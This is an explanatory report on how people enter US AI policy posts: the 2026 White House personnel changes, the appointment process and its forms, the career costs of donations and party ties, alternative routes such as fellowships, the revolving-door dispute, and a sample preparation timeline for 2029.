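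Even Ball, who drafted the plan, had little say over some of the most important decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own export rules, so the plan dealt with enforcing chip controls and not with how strict they should be. After leaving government, Ball argued for a worldwide licensing rule that would favour American buyers, which he had not put in the plan. The month the plan appeared, the administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which arguably mattered more than most of the plan's 90 recommendations.

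Biden's controls on AI chips may be a better example of staff influence. Ball, a critic of Biden's approach, had heard that White House staff heavily shaped them. His account is second-hand, but the careers of the people involved make it plausible. Chhabra and Khan had come from a think tank that studied chip supply chains, and Biden had not campaigned on anything as specific as the controls his administration issued in October 2022. However, Trump's first administration had already moved in the same general direction by restricting sales to Huawei and pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

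The personnel office's screening also limits what an appointee can change. It selects people who can predict what the president wants, and someone who hopes to move AI policy against the president's wishes will probably fail the interview or not last long in the job. Appointees seem to have the most influence on questions where the president has a goal but has not decided how to reach it. AI policy has many such questions because the technology raises new ones faster than campaigns can take positions on them.

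### AI posts that opened in 2026

By autumn 2026, most of the AI team from the transition had left or changed roles. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason. Sacks's post as AI czar was empty. Kratsios stayed, and *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) still described him as OSTP's director on 2 November.

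Events, rather than the electoral calendar, prompted the search for a new AI czar. Trump announced in mid-September that he would appoint one. *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to counter weeks of bad publicity for the AI industry. *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump said Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would be good at the job. Trump appointed him within days. Anyone who wanted the job, or wanted to advise whoever got it, had about two weeks to act.

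Clayton, a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, leads a task force that Trump named the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice-President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should be responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. Its drafters may have the kind of freedom that Ball had in 2025.

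The task force was to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that Miller replaced her five weeks later, on 9 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress. Wiles had coordinated the many departments involved in AI for the previous eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, so her departure left a gap in that coordination.

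Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left later that month. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take over the Senate in January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Miller had pushed him out for lacking the right credentials. Both could be true, because Cairncross could have been forced out and still timed his departure to help Trump.

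Trump picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross. The first reports said Davies would immediately run the cyber office as acting director, but by 23 November the plan was for Clayton to lead it until the Senate voted on Davies, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Under that plan, Clayton would be in charge of intelligence, AI and, temporarily, cybersecurity.

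Clayton, Miller and Davies all held senior posts in the administration before they moved, so outsiders may have a better chance at adviser jobs below that level, such as the one Krishnan left. The new Senate majority could strengthen this pattern in 2027 and 2028, because moving a sitting official or filling a post that needs no vote avoids a confirmation fight with the Democrats.

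## How to prepare for an appointment, and what it costs

Most advice on getting a political appointment says to start long before the election. 80,000 Hours recommends building expertise and connections before an issue becomes urgent, because it may be too late to start once everyone is paying attention. Its example is COVID-19, when longtime biosecurity specialists became sought-after advisers almost overnight. The example leaves out people who specialized in issues that never became urgent. 80,000 Hours partly allows for this by also advising people to stay flexible and build skills and contacts useful in several jobs, since it is hard to know which offices will matter most in five years.

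An appointment is rarely someone's first job in policy. Most people reach the White House after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks, although junior researchers sometimes get entry-level political jobs when their boss joins an administration. The value of credentials depends partly on who wins the election. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

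Newcomers may not need many years, though. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), a guide for people who work on AI safety, estimates that it takes 6 to 12 months to become established in policy circles. Its author thinks people are wrong to wait for an offer from Washington. Nearly everyone the author knew who had gotten a good government job, such as Dean Ball, had first become known in policy.

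Two veterans of Trump's 2016 transition gave similar advice in a training talk for Project 2025 (transcript from The Stennett Report). Rick Dearborn, the transition's executive director, told listeners to volunteer. Ed Corrigan, who ran its domestic policy appointments, told them to treat each appointment as a small campaign. The sheets his team prepared for Trump's senior advisers had very little information about each candidate but always named the people recommending them.

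Corrigan also urged people to join a beachhead team, a group of appointees who enter an agency on inauguration day, before the Senate has confirmed most of the agency's leaders. Members often have no guarantee of a particular job. In 2016 Corrigan put some people who wanted to work at the Justice Department into the Agriculture Department, which had more political posts, so that they could move later. Corrigan favoured getting people in early because many more officials have a say in appointments once the new president takes office.

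These sources agree on starting early and finding people who will vouch for you, but they differ on party loyalty. 80,000 Hours warns that a close association with one party can limit a career, while Corrigan said the main question was whether applicants believed in the new president and wanted to serve. Someone who stays neutral until 2028 keeps more options open, but may have nobody in either party who will recommend them for a political job.

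### From résumé to oath

The formal process has up to seven steps. The details of the forms come from the Center for Presidential Transition's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Political Appointment Process*.

1. The applicant sends a résumé to the transition team or, after the inauguration, to the White House personnel office.
2. Supporters recommend the applicant. In 2016 many of the names came from members of Congress, senior campaign staff and allies of Trump. For a confirmed post, it helps to know one or two senators or their senior aides.
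3. The personnel team interviews the applicant and may send its own questionnaire. Agencies may hold interviews too.
4. After a preliminary offer, the applicant fills in the background forms. National security posts require the SF 86, which runs to more than 100 pages, and other posts the SF 85P. The government is merging the two into a single questionnaire.
5. The applicant also discloses their finances. Most appointees file a public report, OGE Form 278e. Those in junior or less sensitive posts usually file the confidential OGE Form 450.
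6. Ethics officials look for conflicts of interest and agree on remedies, such as selling shares.
7. Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts then go through the Senate. Everyone else can take the oath once the earlier checks are complete.

Applicants use the SF 86 to report close or continuing foreign contacts from the past seven years, including people with whom they share common interests. An AI researcher may therefore have to list collaborators abroad, which is much easier if they have kept records as they went. Applicants with complicated finances often hire a lawyer.

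Applicants may hear nothing for a long time. The Center says that silence does not mean rejection and that repeated calls and emails to the personnel office can hurt an applicant's chances. A supporter who already works with the team can probably raise the applicant's name more safely.

### The odds

About 253,000 people submitted résumés in the days after Obama's election in 2008, or roughly 63 for each of some 4,000 posts. The Center expects a new or second-term administration to receive between 150,000 and 300,000 applications, or about 38 to 75 per post.

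These averages are misleading because personal referral decides many cases. Suppose, using invented shares, that a tenth of the 2008 applicants had influential supporters and that this group got nine tenths of the posts. It would have had 7 applicants for each post it filled, while the other applicants would have numbered about 570 for each of the remaining 400 posts. Two equally able people could therefore face very different odds. The odds also vary by subject. Few of the 4,000 posts involve much work on AI, but few applicants both know the field and suit the president's party.

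Nobody appears to have measured the share of posts that go to people with referrals. *A Public Jobs Board For A Fairer Political Appointee Hiring Process* (Sistla and Cooper, 2024), a memo the Federation of American Scientists published two days after the 2024 election, offers some evidence. Sistla and Cooper's organisation, the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, had trained hundreds of science and technology fellows who were interested in becoming appointees, and the two knew of none who had been appointed except through networking.

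Sistla and Cooper argue that word-of-mouth hiring favours graduates of elite universities and wastes the personnel office's time, since staff must sort through tens of thousands of résumés that are not written for any particular job. They proposed a public jobs board in two phases. In the first, the transition would add 50 to 100 important openings to its general application form, each with a description of two or three sentences. It would prioritise urgent jobs that had no obvious candidate and needed skills rare among campaign staff. In the second, the White House would launch a full board for Schedule C and noncareer executive posts by late 2025. If the board shortened hiring times and attracted better applicants, it would expand to cover every post that needs no Senate vote.

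They estimated that the first phase would take between a third and a half of one employee's time for three months. Maryland's governor already advertised some political jobs this way. The first phase would suit technical AI posts, because campaigns employ few people who could fill them. Connections would still help, because the proposed application form would ask about party affiliation and campaign work, and a president would want trusted people to vouch for the finalists.

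### What an appointment can cost

The longest-lasting drawback may be exclusion by the other party. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that earlier ties to one party, including donations, effectively lock people into that party for many roles. Lynne Parker, who served under both Trump and Biden, is one exception.

Political donations are a particular problem because they are public and easy to search. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes someone who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The author had heard many similar stories about political posts but none about career posts, and guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made it about 20% harder to get a career job under Trump. Screening career applicants by their donations would be illegal. These figures and stories come from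 private conversations, so they are better evidence that donations can matter than of how often they do.

Donating to both parties does not make a person look neutral. The author thinks offsetting a past donation would probably require giving about five times as much to the other side, along with a convincing story about a change of heart. In most cases, the guide advises people who are seriously considering policy work and would serve under a Republican not to donate at all. It also advises against donating for anyone who plans to give less than $500 a year.

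If everyone who understood AI safety followed that advice, politicians who champion the subject would lose their support. The author answers that only people exceptionally well suited to government should hold back, and that Republican administrations are unlikely ever to need more than about 40 of them. This compromise seems sensible for a researcher with no interest in Washington, but a 22-year-old who has not chosen a career gains little from a $50 donation and could lose a job over it.

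The guide also suggests that public links to AI safety, or to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, may be a bigger obstacle than party affiliation. The author thinks this was true under Biden as well as Trump.

Past writing can cause trouble too. Corrigan warned that vetters read everything an applicant has posted, and recalled good candidates who had attacked the eventual winner during the primaries. But 80,000 Hours advises policy writers to write online so that people in the field notice them. It is probably safest to write about policies in detail and leave out remarks about politicians. A record of specific proposals can help an application even if the reader disagrees with some of them.

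Corrigan and Dearborn told senior people to expect a pay cut once appointed, which the donations guide puts at $100,000 or more for some AI specialists. The hours are long, and the job may not last. Chris Fall led CAISI for three months, and Ball stayed at the White House for about four.

An appointee's next job after government can also raise questions. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army secretary. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports a business professor's view that the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Former officials may also face temporary limits on their work for a new employer, so candidates may want to ask an ethics official about these limits before accepting an appointment.

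### Routes that survive a change of party

Career posts are an alternative to appointments, but 80,000 Hours does not recommend starting in a low-level one, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. It is more positive about career posts for people who already have relevant experience. In its *Ask a career advisor*, an adviser told a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy that staying on in 2025 could be worthwhile, because the government had so few people who understood the risks.

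Such jobs are less secure than they were, even apart from Schedule Policy/Career. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the people hired were still on probation, and so much easier to fire, when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. Someone who wants to be in a career post when the next president arrives would do better to start in 2027 than in late 2028.

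Career staff also have to carry out the new president's policies. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) describes how the Trump administration moved the focus of federal AI policy towards faster adoption. An official who joined under Biden to write safeguards could have kept the job but found that the work had changed a lot.

Congressional staff do not lose their jobs when the president changes, but they nearly always work for one party and depend on their member's re-election. The pay starts low and weeks of more than 60 hours are common, but a good staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Democratic committee offices will probably be hiring this winter. Republican committee offices will have less power, although experience there would still count in a future Republican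 administration.

Fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress are often the quickest way in. They offer training, contacts and first-hand experience, and can bypass much of the slow federal hiring process. Most placements end after a year or two, so a fellow still has to find a permanent job. Another option is state government, which is easier to enter than federal offices. States such as California and New York have passed their own laws on advanced AI.

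For someone early in their career, a fellowship followed by a congressional job seems better than preparing only for an appointment. It builds the same connections, and the experience is useful whoever wins in 2028.

### The dispute over the revolving door

Critics object that organised efforts to place experts in government let private interests steer policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

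Their think tank, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. One of the foundation's two main funders, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep such limits. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows hired under the act might be serving their organisations' funders.

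Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The timing also weakens the charge, because the grants began in 2019, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Even so, a donor who pays to build up one group of experts makes a new administration more likely to hire from that group.

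The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, is more concerned with where officials go after leaving government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), also from the group, put the count above 100 nine days later, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Tarun Chhabra, from Biden's National Security Council, is now at Anthropic. The group wants the next Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Its companion tracker, *AI Villains And The Trump Administration*, lists people in and around Trump's administration.

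The Biden tracker shows that AI companies have hired many people who know how the government works. It cannot show how common such moves are, because the researchers searched for former officials at AI companies and did not count those who went elsewhere. They also defined the industry broadly, including consultants and venture capital firms. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks. The watchdog also accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out, but says they could have found work outside AI.

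The main defence of these exchanges is that the government needs expertise it struggles to hire. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes this difficulty partly to slow hiring, uncompetitive pay and the low prestige of the jobs. One of its proposals is a "Tech Force Reserve" of specialists who would help the government without interrupting their private careers. This would ease the shortage, but a reservist who still worked for an AI company could have a greater conflict of interest than someone who had left one.

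Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) examines the later careers of 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee agencies' own use of AI. It finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That is some evidence against the idea that public servants typically use such posts to switch into the AI industry. It does not address the concern about people who come from industry and go back, as Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, did in 2026 (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). The study is also small, and chief AI officers have less say over rules for AI companies than the White House and Commerce Department staff at the centre of the dispute.

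Neither side has shown how often industry ties change an official's decisions, but if the Revolving Door Project persuades the next Democratic president, a job at an AI company in 2027 could rule someone out for an appointment in 2029. Republicans have so far been more welcoming to people from industry. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios all came from technology or investment firms.

### Preparing for January 2029

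In July 2026, former Obama and Biden officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to shape the Democratic Party's approach to AI before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. The forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and to have its fellows brief lawmakers from the autumn. Former senior officials will advise the fellows, so the fellowship could be a good way to meet people who may help to staff a Democratic administration.

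Republicans have less need to prepare from outside while they hold the White House. But the America First Policy Institute is still producing plans for AI staffing, and Ball and Krishnan have moved to AI policy work outside government. Any of them could supply people and proposals to the next Republican nominee.

The plan below is for two imaginary people, a recent computer science graduate who leans Democratic and a senior chip specialist at a think tank who leans Republican.

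| Period | Recent graduate | Senior specialist |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to March 2027 | Have 20 to 30 informal conversations with people in policy. Apply for fellowships and jobs with Democrats in Congress. | Ask contacts about adviser posts that are open now. Start a record of foreign contacts and investments. |
| April to December 2027 | Learn how bills and budgets work. Publish a few short pieces on one AI issue. | Write two or three proposals that agencies could carry out under existing law. Test them on former Commerce Department officials. |
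| January to March 2028 | Volunteer for a primary campaign without attacking its rivals online. | Offer advice to more than one Republican campaign. |
| April to October 2028 | Volunteer for the nominee's transition. Ask two or three senior people to act as referees. | Get to know likely agency review leaders. Arrange leave for November to January. |
| 7 November 2028 to 20 January 2029, if their party wins | Apply for Schedule C posts and take a beachhead place if one comes up. | Join the Commerce Department's landing team. Draft the disclosure forms and contact senators' staff. |
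| The same period, if their party loses | Stay in Congress or look at state governments. | Stay at the think tank and update the proposals. |

The specialist may not have to wait until 2029, because adviser posts keep opening under Trump. The graduate should settle the question of donations before giving anything in the primaries. Neither should resign in 2028 in the hope of an appointment. Nonprofits can let staff keep their jobs while working on a transition, as the Heritage Foundation did for Corrigan in 2016.
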